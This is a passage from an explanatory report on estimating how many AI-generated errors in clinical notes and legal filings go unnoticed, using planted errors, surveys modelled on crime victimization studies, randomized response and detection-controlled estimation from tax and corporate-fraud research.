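### Testing whether planted errors are as easy to find as real ones

The formula assumes that reviewers catch planted and real errors at the same rate. If the planted errors are easier to find, the estimated catch rate will be too high and the estimated total too low. The opposite happens if they are harder to find.

Testers can first break the results down by type of error. Suppose half of the law firm's 40 planted errors were non-existent cases and half misrepresented real ones. The numbers in the table are invented.

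| Type | Planted | Planted errors caught | Real errors found | Estimated real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases | 20 | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Misrepresentations | 20 | 2 | 20 | 200 |
| Sum | 40 | 12 | 60 | 280 |

The totals of the first three columns are the same as before, but the estimate rises from 200 to 280. The pooled calculation was too low because misrepresentations made up half of the planted errors but most of the real ones. The estimate by type is imprecise, though, because its figure of 200 misrepresentations is based on reviewers catching just two of the 20 planted ones. The 95% interval for that catch rate is about 3% to 30%, which is consistent with about 70 to 700 real misrepresentations.

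Planted errors can be easier or harder to notice than real errors of the same type. To check for this, the tester can mix planted errors with real ones that reviewers found, and ask experts to guess which are which. If they guess much better than chance, the planted errors are unrealistic. The tester can also take the errors that one reviewer caught and see how many a second reviewer also finds. If the second reviewer finds 12 of the 20 planted errors (60%) but 27 of the 30 real ones (90%), the planted errors are probably harder to catch than the real errors that people notice.

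Neither check covers real errors that everyone missed. To find those, auditors have to compare a random sample of reviewed notes with recordings of the consultations and measure the share of real errors that reviewers caught. If that share is close to the catch rate for planted errors, the hospital can keep using planted errors between audits, which is much cheaper.

The most realistic errors to plant are ones that AI systems have actually made. Errors that clinicians have corrected in past drafts are easy to collect, but somebody has already noticed them, so a set drawn only from them would be too easy to catch. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, suggest another source. They planted 20 interpreter mistakes in scripted consultations in Spanish and English, and two AI scribes carried 11 and 12 of them into their notes. When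 the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, one scribe wrote that there were "no other hearing problems". The experiment tested only the scribes, but researchers could give notes like these to reviewers. The errors would have the fluent wording of real AI output, and no patient would be at risk.

Workload also affects the catch rate. In another invented example, reviewers catch 16 of 40 planted errors on quiet days and 8 of 40 on busy days, and they find 40 real errors on each kind of day. Separate estimates give 100 real errors on quiet days and 200 on busy ones, 300 in total, while pooling the data gives 267. A test run only in a quiet week would overstate the reviewers' usual catch rate.

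Planting too many errors can make reviewers unusually alert. But if a tester plants one error in every 100 drafts, planting 40 takes 4,000 drafts, so a small clinic may need a year or more to get a usable result.

### Planting omissions

It is unclear whether people find omissions harder to catch than wrong statements. O'Kane and colleagues think they may be, because a reviewer has to recognise that something is absent. But *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The simulation had only four errors, too few to settle the question. Its physicians could also check each draft against the patient's message, while a doctor reviewing a scribe's note often has only memory to check it against.

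AI reviewers can catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Fox and colleagues planted single errors in clinical notes and had AI models check the notes against transcripts. In one setup, a Gemini model flagged 91% of the notes with added or altered content but only 20% of those with an omission, and wrongly flagged 2% of correct notes. Suppose a hypothetical hospital had 100 notes with each kind of error. The model would flag 111 of the 200. If the hospital had measured the catch rate by planting only added or altered content, it would divide 111 by 0.91 and estimate that 122 notes had errors.

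So a fair test has to include omissions, but planting one takes more than deleting a sentence, because the same fact may appear elsewhere in the note. Of 1,791 facts that Fox and colleagues located in correct notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact, and only 71 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared somewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

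If testers keep only the cases where a fact was removed completely, they will mostly be testing facts that appeared once in the note. Real omissions can be partial, as when a finding is missing from the examination section but the doctor's conclusions still refer to it. The best of the eight basic AI reviewers did barely better than chance when the fact was still fully stated elsewhere in the note. Testers should therefore plant partial omissions as well and report the results separately.

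### Reviewers who know about the test

Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably look harder. Suppose the law firm warns its reviewers, and they catch 24 of the 40 planted errors and 120 real ones. The estimate for those briefs is still 120 / 0.6 = 200, because the extra care helped with both kinds of error. But their normal catch rate is lower. If they go back to catching 30% the next month and find 60 real errors, a firm that still assumed 60% would estimate 100 errors when there were 200.

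Reviewers can learn to recognise planted errors, for example if the tester always changes a date. They then catch more planted errors without catching more real ones, so the estimated total number of errors is too low even for the work reviewed during the test.

Secret tests avoid both problems but could easily damage trust. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that planted errors will appear during the year, without saying when or where. Reporting results for the whole team would also give individual reviewers less reason to warn one another.

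### Keeping planted errors away from patients and courts

The safest method is to plant errors in copies. Reviewers check the copy for the test, while the original goes through normal review and on to the patient's record or the court. This takes extra time, and reviewers who realise they have a copy may be less careful.

Planting errors in live drafts is a better measure of everyday review, but only if the organisation can reliably take the errors out again:

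1. Someone other than the reviewer saves the original draft and records the exact wording and position of every planted error.
2. The software blocks anyone from signing, sending or filing the version with planted errors.
3. When the reviewer finishes, the tester records which planted errors the reviewer caught and then reveals all of them.
4. The reviewer transfers any genuine corrections to the original draft and signs that version.
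5. A second person checks the signed version against the list of planted errors.

The tester has to withdraw the errors before the note is signed because, as Sorin and Klang point out, other clinicians and AI tools may copy, summarise or code a signed note. Correcting the note later would not correct those copies. Hospitals should also exclude from the test any notes that a colleague might need within minutes, such as those from an emergency department.

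It is probably best to plant errors only in copies of court filings. A lawyer working to a deadline could file the wrong version by accident, and a judge might doubt that explanation, since the lawyer in *Prososki* gave the same one.

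## Surveying professionals, clients and patients

Planting errors measures how often reviewers notice mistakes, but it doesn't show what people do when they notice a real one. They may correct it quietly, write to the other side in private, or tell a court or regulator. We can find out by asking them. For half a century, criminologists have used victimization surveys to ask a sample of people what crimes they have experienced, including any they never reported. A similar survey about AI errors could estimate p₂, the share of noticed errors that someone reports.

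### How the crime surveys work

The US National Crime Victimization Survey is the main model. In a typical year it covers about 240,000 people in 150,000 households, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which commissions it from the Census Bureau. It works as follows:

1. The Census Bureau draws a random sample of addresses. Everyone aged 12 or over who lives at one of them is eligible.
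2. Interviewers begin with screening questions, such as whether anyone has attacked or threatened the person. These are short and give examples, to jog the memory.
3. All the questions cover a fixed recall period, the six months before the month of the interview.
4. For each event that comes up, the interviewer fills in an incident report with the time, the place and what happened. Statisticians classify the crime from these details rather than from the answer to the screening question.
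5. The interviewer asks whether the police learned of the crime and, if not, why nobody told them.
6. Interviewers return every six months for three and a half years, seven interviews in all.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales also uses a random sample, screening questions and a detailed form for each incident, and asks whether the police found out about it. But its recall period is twelve months, and it has traditionally interviewed each person only once.

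Tapp and Coen (2025) report in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that police learned of about 48% of violent victimizations and 30% of property victimizations in 2024, the last year of the old American questionnaire. Police learned of 75% of vehicle thefts but only 25% of other household thefts. Victims who didn't report a crime may have thought it too trivial, doubted that the police could help, feared reprisals or not wanted to get the offender into trouble. A lawyer who finds an invented case in a colleague's brief could keep quiet for any of these reasons.

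Another advantage of surveys is that outsiders can run them. Cantor and Lynch point out in *Self-Report Surveys as Measures of Crime and Criminal Victimization* that people suspected the police of manipulating crime figures because the police had an interest in them, and trusted the Census Bureau more. Hospitals, law firms and AI companies have a similar interest in their own error counts.

### What known victims failed to mention

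Before the American survey began, researchers tested whether people would mention crimes known to the police. In these "reverse record checks", they took victims' names from police files, interviewed the victims as if for an ordinary survey, and counted how many mentioned the crime.

The U.S. Department of Justice published the results for San Jose, California, in 1972. Researchers sampled 620 people who had been victims in 1970 and interviewed 394 of them in January 1971. The interviewers did not know that the names came from the police. Of the 394 victims, 74% mentioned the crime. The share was 90% for burglary, 81% for other theft, 76% for robbery, 67% for rape and 48% for assault. Victims mentioned 75% of violent crimes by strangers and 58% of those by acquaintances, but only 4 of 18 by relatives.

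Forgetting alone can hardly explain that last figure. Some victims probably didn't want to talk about a relative, or didn't think of the attack as a crime. Professionals may be just as reluctant to mention a partner's mistake, or may think it too ordinary to report in a survey.

The 74% also can't serve as a general correction factor. Schneider (1981) warns that victims known to the authorities may not represent all victims, and that the ones researchers interview may differ from those they don't. *Matching Survey Responses to Official Records*, a later record check, found that the match rate varied markedly with how strictly the researchers defined a match.

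People probably remember an event better if they reported it, which would make the survey overstate p₂. Suppose lawyers noticed 1,000 AI errors and reported 500 of them. If they tell an interviewer about 80% of the reported errors and 40% of the unreported ones (invented figures), the survey counts 400 reported errors and 200 unreported ones. The estimated share of noticed errors that were reported is then two thirds, when the true share is half.

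Researchers could run a reverse record check on AI errors by adding lawyers from Charlotin's database to a general survey without telling the interviewers. The share who mentioned their own case would probably be an upper limit on the reporting rate for AI errors in general, since a court's public reprimand is hard to forget.

### Events that move into the recall period

People also report real events that happened before the period a survey asks about, an error survey researchers call telescoping. It happens mostly because people remember dates poorly. In San Jose, victims placed 67% of crimes from the previous month in the correct month, but only about a third of those from four or more months earlier.

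The usual remedy is bounding, which means giving respondents a clear starting point. In the American survey, the interviewer can remind people what they reported six months earlier and ask only about events since then. Tourangeau and McNeeley (2003), in *Measuring Crime and Crime Victimization*, review how much difference this makes. In a 1964 study of household repairs, people without such a reminder reported 55% more jobs than people who had one. Loftus and Marburger used a public event as the starting point. Six months after Mount St. Helens erupted, they asked some people about crimes "during the last six months" and others about crimes since the eruption. The vaguer wording produced about six times as many reports of crime in one experiment. It produced 2 to 2.5 times as many as New Year's Day did in two others, and 1.3 times as many as a specific date.

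The ratios vary too much to correct an unbounded survey afterwards, so a survey about AI errors should name a starting date that respondents will remember, such as New Year's Day or the day their firm introduced the software. A shorter period also helps respondents say when an error happened. The San Jose researchers found that twelve months was no worse than six for learning whether a crime had happened, but that people dated crimes more accurately if they had happened within the last six months.

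### Who answers, and what the wording suggests to them

Fewer people now agree to take part. In 2023, 63% of eligible American households completed an interview, as did 82% of eligible people within those households. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) gives 53% and 78% for 2025, so only about four in ten eligible people took part. Statisticians weight the answers to match the population's known characteristics, but they can't do this for an experience they can measure only through the survey. In a survey about AI errors, the estimate would be too high if clients with a grievance were especially keen to answer, and too low if lawyers with something to hide were especially reluctant.

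Wording can matter as much as who responds. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics gave a random half of its sample a redesigned questionnaire and the other half the old one. The violent victimization rate was 23.3 per 1,000 people with the old version and 28.7 with the new one. Excluding vandalism, which only the new total includes, the property crime rates were 97.6 and about 128 per 1,000 households. *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) notes that the gap was generally larger for crimes that victims often don't report. The rate of rape and sexual assault was 2.0 with the old version and 3.2 with the new one, while the robbery rate was 2.2 with both. Chance may explain part of these differences, since each version went to only half the usual sample. If the new questionnaire uncovers more unreported crime, the true share of violent crime that reaches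 the police is probably below 48%.

Respondents also take hints from a survey's title and sponsor. Tourangeau and McNeeley suggest that an official crime survey leads people to leave out borderline events, while an informal survey about sexual victimization may lead them to include events that don't fit the definition. Fisher and Cullen compared screening answers with detailed incident reports in a survey of college women. They classified as rape only about a quarter of the incidents that women mentioned in response to the rape questions, though answers to other questions revealed some additional rapes. By the same logic, a "Survey of AI Harms" would probably collect many complaints that have little to do with AI, and a disciplinary body's survey would probably collect too few complaints.

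### What a survey cannot learn from people who noticed nothing

Surveys reveal unreported errors much better than undetected ones, because even respondents with perfect honesty and memory can't report errors they never noticed. Tourangeau and McNeeley mention that some crime victims don't know that a crime has taken place, and this must be far more common with professional mistakes. People usually notice a missing car, but a client whose lawyer left out the best argument sees only that the case was lost, and a patient may never read the note that lists the wrong drug.

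In an invented example, 2,000 lawyers answer a survey and 60 of them describe a convincing AI error in a filed brief. Someone reported 15 of these errors to a court, so p₂ is about 25%, with a 95% interval from 16% to 37%. If courts received 1,000 such reports that year, lawyers noticed roughly 4,000 errors, or between 2,700 and 6,300. This figure is N × p₁, so to get the total, N, the analyst would still have to divide by p₁, the share of errors that people notice, which has to come from an audit or from planted errors. At the 30% catch rate of the law firm in the earlier example, the total would be about 13,000.

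Different respondents notice different things, so it helps to survey several groups. Opposing lawyers are well placed to spot invented cases and have little reason to hide someone else's mistake. Patients know what they told the doctor. However, several people may then report the same error. When a crime has several victims, the American crime survey divides each victim's weight by the number of victims. A survey about AI errors could similarly ask how many people, including the respondent, noticed the error and divide by that number.

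Interviewers can also ask patients to open their latest note online before answering. Some will discover errors they had missed. They still won't recognise every mistake, especially in technical passages, but the survey will include errors that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

### Why surveys exaggerate rare events

A few careless answers can swamp a survey about something rare. Suppose 0.1% of clients truly had an AI error in their case and all of them say so, while 1% of the other clients say yes by mistake. The survey shows

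0.1% × 100% + 99.9% × 1% ≈ 1.1%

which is eleven times the true figure, and about ten in eleven of the yes answers are false. As with false alarms in a random audit, subtracting them afterwards requires knowing their rate very precisely.

The bias remains even if people who had an experience are much more likely to answer wrongly than people who didn't. Tourangeau and McNeeley give an example based on an argument by Hemenway. If 1% of adults had an experience and a quarter of them deny it, while one in 40 of the others claims it by mistake, the survey result is about 3.2%. The result is too high because most people never had the experience and can only err by claiming it.

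Follow-up questions help because people who misunderstood the original question usually can't describe a suitable event. If follow-up questions removed nine in ten of the false answers in the first example, the survey would show 0.2%, still twice the true figure. A larger sample would reduce only the chance variation, which is large for rare events. One American survey estimated that 0.7% of women had been raped in the previous year, from about 23 of its 3,220 respondents.

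The problem is much smaller for common events. If 30% of doctors had found an error in an AI draft and 1% of the rest mistakenly reported finding one, the survey would show 30.7%.

### The dispute over defensive gun use

Survey estimates of how often Americans use guns to defend themselves against crime differ enormously. McDowall and Wiersema used the national crime survey to estimate about 65,000 uses a year between 1987 and 1990. Kleck's survey of 1,228 registered voters implied 800,000 to 1 million a year, and a later survey by Kleck and Gertz implied 2.5 million.

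The surveys differed in almost every respect. Kleck asked whether anyone in the household had used a handgun for protection in the past five years, even without firing it. Five years is a long period with no clear starting point, and the question could include someone who merely kept a gun in the car. The national survey covers six months, and its interviewers bring up self-defence only after a respondent has mentioned a crime. Kleck's defenders object that many people don't mention the crime, so the interviewer never learns about the gun.

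Kleck and Gertz's estimate rests on 66 people who answered yes, out of nearly 5,000 surveyed. Each represents roughly 38,000 defensive gun uses a year, so two mistaken yes answers would add more than the national survey's entire estimate. If about 1.3% of respondents answered yes by mistake, that would account for all 66.

McDowall, Loftin and Presser tested the effect of wording by asking 3,006 likely gun owners both sets of questions, each covering the past year. Kleck's questions produced three times as many reports, and only 9 of the 89 reports came up in answer to both sets. Wording therefore matters, but a threefold difference is far smaller than the gap between the original surveys, which was about fourteenfold for Kleck's first survey and nearly fortyfold for the second. False answers and telescoping could plausibly account for much of the rest. The national survey probably misses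 some real cases too, but these data don't show how many.

A survey that asked clients "Has AI ever harmed your case?" would have the weaknesses of Kleck's questions, and most clients would also have no way of knowing the answer.

### Surveys of doctors and lawyers who use AI

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, of whom 141 used an AI scribe. Among these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation, and 32% said errors occurred often or always. With so few users, sampling error alone gives the 44% figure a 95% confidence interval of 36% to 52%. Half considered the errors insignificant or minor, but 14% rated them significant to critical. Users said they saw more errors when several people were in the room (38%), when the patient had a complex history (35%) and when the patient's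 first language was not English (31%).

These figures, like the physicians' ratings in the Davis pilot, cover only errors that doctors noticed, mostly in drafts they could still correct. In the British survey, 16% of users said they corrected at most a tenth of their notes, a figure as hard to interpret as the unedited notes in the Davis pilot.

The sample is also unlikely to be typical. Only 21% of the doctors invited by email completed the survey, and another 402 respondents came through an advertisement on a website for doctors. Blease and colleagues call it a convenience sample and warn that early adopters may judge the technology too favourably, which would make errors look rarer or milder than they are for doctors in general. The questionnaire covered errors, corrections, workload and patient consent, but apparently not whether doctors had reported the errors, so it can't be used to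 estimate p₂.

Most of these doctors also saw more than 25 patients a day, and nobody can recall every faulty draft from several months. The American crime survey handles frequent, similar crimes by collecting details only about the latest one and counting at most ten per person. For AI scribes, it would be simpler to ask doctors about their last ten notes, ideally with the notes open on the screen.

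Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70% of lawyers surveyed use AI in legal research, and infers that hallucinations in filings are probably far more common than reports suggest. The inference is plausible, but the 70% figure measures only AI use, so it can't show what share of the errors lawyers catch before filing.

### A short questionnaire

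The questions below are a draft for an online survey that people complete by themselves. They cover only documents that someone has already filed or signed.

| Topic | Lawyers and doctors | Clients and patients |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of work | Since New Year's Day, how many briefs have you filed, or notes have you signed? For how many did you use AI? | Since New Year's Day, has a lawyer filed a document for you, or a doctor written a note about you? Did you read it? |
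| Screening | Since then, have you noticed any of these in a filed brief or signed note, your own or someone else's: a source that does not exist, a false quotation, an invented fact, an important omission? | Did you notice any of these: something that never happened, something important that was missing, a wrong name, date or drug? |
| Details | Think of the latest one. When did someone file or sign the document? What was wrong, and how did you find out? | What was wrong, and how do you know? |
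| Origin | What makes you think that AI produced the error? | Did anyone tell you that AI helped to write the document? |
| Other people | How many other people noticed it, as far as you know? | Did anyone else notice it? |
| Reporting | Whom did you tell? Did anyone inform the court, the patient or an incident register? If not, why not? | Whom did you tell? Did they correct it? If you told nobody, why not? |

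The first question asks for the number of documents, the denominator for an error rate, which most usage surveys lack. The screening questions list concrete examples. They don't mention AI, because clients seldom know whether it was involved and might guess. Researchers then decide from the details whether each answer describes an AI error, ideally without knowing whether anyone reported it. A neutral title such as "Survey on Professional Documents" would make respondents less likely to report every annoyance with AI.

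Researchers should try the questions on a few people first. Blease and colleagues piloted theirs with five doctors, who found some unclear wording. A larger pilot could also include people whose documents an auditor has already checked, to measure how often respondents miss real errors or report false ones.

### Asking professionals to admit their own mistakes

Lawyers may not want to admit that they filed a brief with an invented case and kept quiet about it. An easy first step toward honest answers is to let them respond on a screen instead of to an interviewer. Tourangeau and McNeeley cite a review in which self-completed questionnaires typically raised reported marijuana use by 30%. In a survey of adolescent boys, some of the most sensitive questions produced four times as many admissions on a computer with headphones as on paper.

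Randomized response gives people stronger protection. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965, and a later version uses a die. Each lawyer rolls it before answering the question "Have you found an AI error in a brief you had filed and told nobody?" Lawyers must answer yes if they roll a one, no if they roll a six, and truthfully if they roll anything else. Nobody else sees the roll, so a yes does not prove that the lawyer kept quiet about an error.

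The researcher can still calculate the share of lawyers who hid an error. If that share is π, then

share of yes answers = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

Suppose 25% of the lawyers answer yes. About 16.7% had to answer yes because they rolled a one, which leaves 8.3%. These come from the two thirds who answered honestly, so the estimated share of lawyers who have hidden an error is π = 8.3% / (2/3) = 12.5%. A lawyer who answered yes has a 42% chance of having hidden an error, because the other yes answers came from lawyers who rolled a one.

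This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 lawyers, the 95% interval around 12.5% runs from about 8.5% to 16.5%. A direct question answered honestly would give about 10.5% to 14.5%, and randomized response would need nearly four times as many respondents to match that. Randomized response is therefore useless for very rare events. If only 0.1% of lawyers had hidden an error, the margin of error with 1,000 respondents would be about plus or minus 3.5 percentage points.

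The method also assumes that people follow the die roll, but some innocent lawyers will refuse to say yes even when they roll a one. If a tenth of all respondents answered no regardless of the roll, the share of yes answers would fall from 25% to 22.5% and the estimate from 12.5% to 8.75%. Researchers can check for this by including a harmless question for which they know the true share of yes answers, such as whether the respondent was born in January to March, and seeing whether the calculation gives that share.

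## Inferring hidden errors from changes in detection effort

A survey depends on what people remember and are willing to admit. Ordinary error records can also help to estimate how many errors people missed, if the records cover a period when people suddenly began checking much more carefully. When the work is comparable and only the scrutiny has changed, the increase in errors found measures how many went unnoticed before.

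In an invented example, a court's staff normally find AI errors in 1% of briefs. For one month they look up every citation and read every cited case, and they find errors in 3%. If briefs were no worse that month than usual, at least 3% of briefs normally contain an error, so the normal checks catch at most a third of faulty briefs. They may catch fewer, because the closer check also misses errors. If it catches 80% of faulty briefs, then 3.75% of briefs are faulty and the normal checks catch about 27% of them.

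This method changes the check and requires the error rate to stay the same, whereas the comparison with the years before AI keeps the check the same and looks for a change in errors. If the staff had picked briefs that already looked suspicious, and 3% of those were faulty compared with 1.5% of ordinary briefs, the normal checks would be catching two thirds of faulty briefs rather than one third.

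False alarms and luck can also distort the estimate. If the staff read 1,000 briefs in each period, they found 10 faulty ones in the first and 30 in the second. If 6 of the 30 were false alarms, the limit rises from 33% to 42%. Even without false alarms, the ratio of 10 to 30 has a 95% interval of about 16% to 68% because of chance. Warning lawyers in advance is a smaller problem. If they took more care and only 2% of their briefs were faulty, the staff would conclude that normal checks catch at most half of faulty briefs, which is still true but less informative.

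### Feinstein's detection-controlled estimation

The economist Jonathan Feinstein turned this reasoning into a statistical method, which he used on safety inspections of nuclear power plants and set out in general form in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990). It starts from the equation

r = p × q

where r is the chance that a piece of work has a recorded error, p the chance that it contains an error, and q the chance that an existing error is detected and recorded. In the notation used for court filings at the start, q is p₁ × p₂ × p₃. A clean record can mean that there was no error or that everyone missed it, so its probability is (1 − p) + p × (1 − q), or 1 − p × q.

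As with the court counts, the records give only the product of p and q. A recorded rate of 2% could mean that judges catch every faulty brief or only a tenth of them, and more briefs of the same kind would not help tell which. The analyst needs something that changes q but not p, such as a difference between inspectors who check similar work.

Suppose one tax examiner finds evasion on 30% of returns and another finds it on 15%. If the tax office assigns returns without regard to the examiners' skill, the first examiner is twice as likely as the second to catch an evader. Evasion must occur on at least 30% of returns, so the second examiner catches at most half of the evaders.

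Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the method to American tax audits from 1982 and 1985. One equation predicted how much income a taxpayer hid, from characteristics such as income and running a business. Another predicted what fraction of it the examiner found, with a separate term for each examiner who had handled at least 15 cases (43 examiners a year). Feinstein then estimated the values in both equations that made the actual audit results most likely.

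The average examiner detected about half of the evasion. The multiplier for converting detected evasion to total evasion was 1.96 for 1985. The tax authority had its own multipliers, largely from a 1976 study in which examiners went over returns again with information they did not normally have. The two approaches gave estimates of $83.7 billion and $84.9 billion for the total tax gap in 1987.

Other results are less reassuring than that agreement. When Feinstein analysed hidden income and overstated deductions separately for 1982, the model implied that examiners were worse at detecting false deductions, although these leave a paper trail, which he found troubling. The multiplier for hidden income alone was 2.38 in 1982 and 3.03 in 1985. The data can show that one examiner is better than another, but absolute detection rates depend on how much the best examiners miss. The estimate of that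 amount depends partly on the mathematical form the analyst chose for the equations. Across versions of the model, the estimated share of evasion that the best examiners found ranged from about 75% to over 90%.

Feinstein shows that the absolute levels cannot be determined when both chances are exponential functions. He therefore suggests giving a set of reference cases to examiners known to be outstanding. A hospital could do something similar by assigning signed notes to reviewers at random and having its best reviewers check some of the notes against recordings.

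Other researchers accept that the discovered cases only narrow the prevalence of misconduct to a range, as in *A Bayesian partial identification approach to inferring the prevalence of accounting misconduct* (2014). The analyst's prior assumptions affect where in that range the estimate falls, as they do in the Bayesian versions of capture-recapture.

Confusing p with q can also mislead people who only want to know what causes errors. *The Importance of Separating the Probability of Committing and Detecting Misstatements* (Barton, 2024) makes this point about companies that correct their published accounts, since researchers see only the misstatements that somebody later detected. Similarly, a court with many recorded AI errors may have careless lawyers or unusually attentive judges.

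### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed about corporate fraud

A sudden change in scrutiny can be easier to interpret than the constant differences in ability among tax examiners. In late 2001 the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies. All of them had to find a new auditor, while journalists and investors searched their accounts for similar fraud.

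In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used this as a natural experiment, an event that resembles an experiment although no researcher arranged it. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Companies did not yet expect the scrutiny when this misconduct began, so the scrutiny could not have deterred them.

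The researchers assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their fraud. Under these assumptions, the normal detection rate is the share of other companies caught divided by the share of Andersen clients caught. The table gives the results for four measures of misconduct, with case numbers calculated from the totals and ratios that the researchers published.

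| Measure | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud exposed by auditors | 7 | 14 | 29% |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 | 117 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 15 | 48 | 47% |
| Enforcement by the market regulator, the SEC | 13 | 46 | 52% |

For corrected accounts, for example, the rates are 4.9% (117 / 2,404) and 14.4% (51 / 353), a ratio of 34%. Dyck and colleagues consider the first two measures the most reliable, because new auditors are well placed to find false accounts but not, say, secret price fixing. Combining those two measures gives their best estimate of 33%, with a 95% interval of 24% to 45%.

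They then divided the recorded misconduct by this rate. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large companies were committing securities fraud that later came to light, so about 10% were committing it in total (3.4% / 0.33). The cases ended in settlements and no court established intent, so the word "fraud" needs some care.

The 10% estimate from Dyck and colleagues is not strictly a lower bound, although they describe it as one. They divide the rate of shareholder lawsuits by a detection rate taken from the two other measures. Dividing by the lawsuits' own detection rate of 47% gives 7.2%, which remains a lower bound even if the scrutiny missed some fraud. Raising the estimate from 7.2% to 10% requires assuming that people normally detect all these kinds of misconduct at the same rate.

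### Objections to the fraud estimate

The comparison would fail if Andersen's clients were already more prone to misreporting than other companies, a reasonable suspicion given that Andersen audited Enron. Dyck and colleagues compared the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no significant evidence of this. Andersen's clients corrected their accounts somewhat more often (16.4%, compared with 13.7% of other companies), but the difference could be due to chance. If it was real and reflected more misreporting, the detection rate for corrected accounts would be about 40% instead of 34%.

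The two groups also had different mixes of industries. Utilities made up 20.5% of Andersen's clients but 10% of other companies. The researchers repeated the analysis without one industry at a time and report that the results were substantially unchanged. For corrected accounts, the rate did stay between 31% and 37%. But for fraud exposed by auditors, leaving out communication and transport companies raised the rate from 29% to 59%. Andersen's clients had only seven such cases, so a few companies in one industry can change the result.

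The scrutiny was also less thorough than the calculation assumes. *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change* (Blouin, Grein and Rountree, 2007) examined 407 former Andersen clients, many of which followed their old audit team to its new firm. Companies with more aggressive accounting were more likely to do so. Those that chose an entirely new team showed no clear improvement in their accounts. Aggressive accounting is not the same as fraud, and the study left out Andersen's offices in New York, Houston and Chicago. But if the most questionable companies kept their old auditors, some fraud probably stayed hidden, and the true detection rate is below 33%. The true rate would also be lower if vigilance increased at all companies after Enron, because the other 2,404 companies would not represent normal times.

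Nervous new auditors could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. If they required former Andersen clients to correct accounts that another auditor would have accepted, some of the 51 corrections reflect a stricter standard rather than hidden misreporting. The normal detection rate would then be higher than 34%.

Scrutiny might also have brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway. In that case, former Andersen clients should have had fewer cases than other companies in the following years. Dyck and colleagues checked 2004 to 2006 and found no significant difference between the groups on any of three measures. For shareholder lawsuits, however, the ratio was 63%, and with only 53 cases the comparison could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

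Estimates by other methods vary widely. In *The prevalence and price distorting effects of undetected financial misrepresentation*, Alawadhi, Karpoff and colleagues (2020) used a prediction model trained on enforcement cases to estimate that 22.3% of listed companies were misrepresenting their finances. Dyck and colleagues cite a model by Zakolyukina in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. These studies cover different companies and definitions, but they support the view that much misconduct goes undetected, though not a precise multiplier of three.

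### Court-ordered audits and other legal counterparts

Courts could similarly increase scrutiny by ordering an audit of a sanctioned lawyer's other filings. Such an audit of the lawyer in *Prososki*, for instance, would probably show whether the brief with 57 errors was an exception. But a court would order the audit because someone had already caught the lawyer, whereas Andersen's clients came under suspicion because of what had happened at another company.

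An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 20,000 lawyers who each file 20 briefs a year, 1,000 are careless and file four faulty ones each. The others file no faulty briefs. That makes 4,000 faulty briefs out of 400,000, or 1%. Each faulty brief has a 10% chance of being noticed, so people notice 400 of them. About 344 of the careless lawyers have at least one faulty brief noticed (1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%). At the end of the year, the courts audit everything those lawyers filed.

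The audits find errors in 20% of the briefs, twenty times the share among all lawyers. They also overstate the detection rate. The 344 audited lawyers filed 1,376 faulty briefs, and people had noticed 400 of these, or 29%, although the true detection rate is 10%. The audited rate is too high because the audits cover every noticed faulty brief but miss most of the unnoticed ones, which came from lawyers nobody caught. Excluding the one brief that triggered each audit leaves 56 noticed out of 1,032, or 5%, which is too low.

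Real audits would have further biases. Lawyers who file glaring errors get caught sooner, so the errors of lawyers who have been caught are probably easier to notice than average. Opponents in a sanctioned lawyer's other cases may also start checking as soon as they read about the sanction. An auditor should therefore record when people first noticed each error and separate errors found before the first sanction from those found later.

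These audits are still valuable because they expose errors that nobody had noticed, and a collection of them would show what such errors look like. Testers could use them as realistic planted errors. For an estimate of the detection rate, it would be better to find cases in which the reason for the scrutiny has nothing to do with the individual lawyer's record:

- A legal research company discovers that a faulty update invented citations, and courts recheck the filings of all its customers. This is the closest parallel to Andersen, though it covers only errors made with that product.
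- A law firm checks every lawyer's filings after a scandal involving one of them. The others did not attract suspicion themselves, but they share the same software and supervision.
- A court begins checking every citation on a fixed date and includes briefs that lawyers filed before the announcement, when they could not yet have become more careful.
- A court assigns cases to judges at random, and some judges have every citation checked while others don't. The judges are then like Feinstein's tax examiners.

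Random assignment is the most convincing of these because it makes the judges' cases comparable, apart from chance differences. Lawyers may take more care if they know they have a strict judge, but that would only make the other judges look better at catching errors than they are. The analyst would also have to count errors the same way for every judge, because a strict judge may write about a wrong page number that a colleague would silently correct.

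### Why multipliers from medicine do not transfer

Multipliers borrowed from other fields are a poor substitute for this work, because they can vary widely even within one field. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared reports of drug side effects with the number found by closer monitoring. The median share that went unreported was 94%, which implies a multiplier of about 17. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, which implies multipliers from about 6 to 50.

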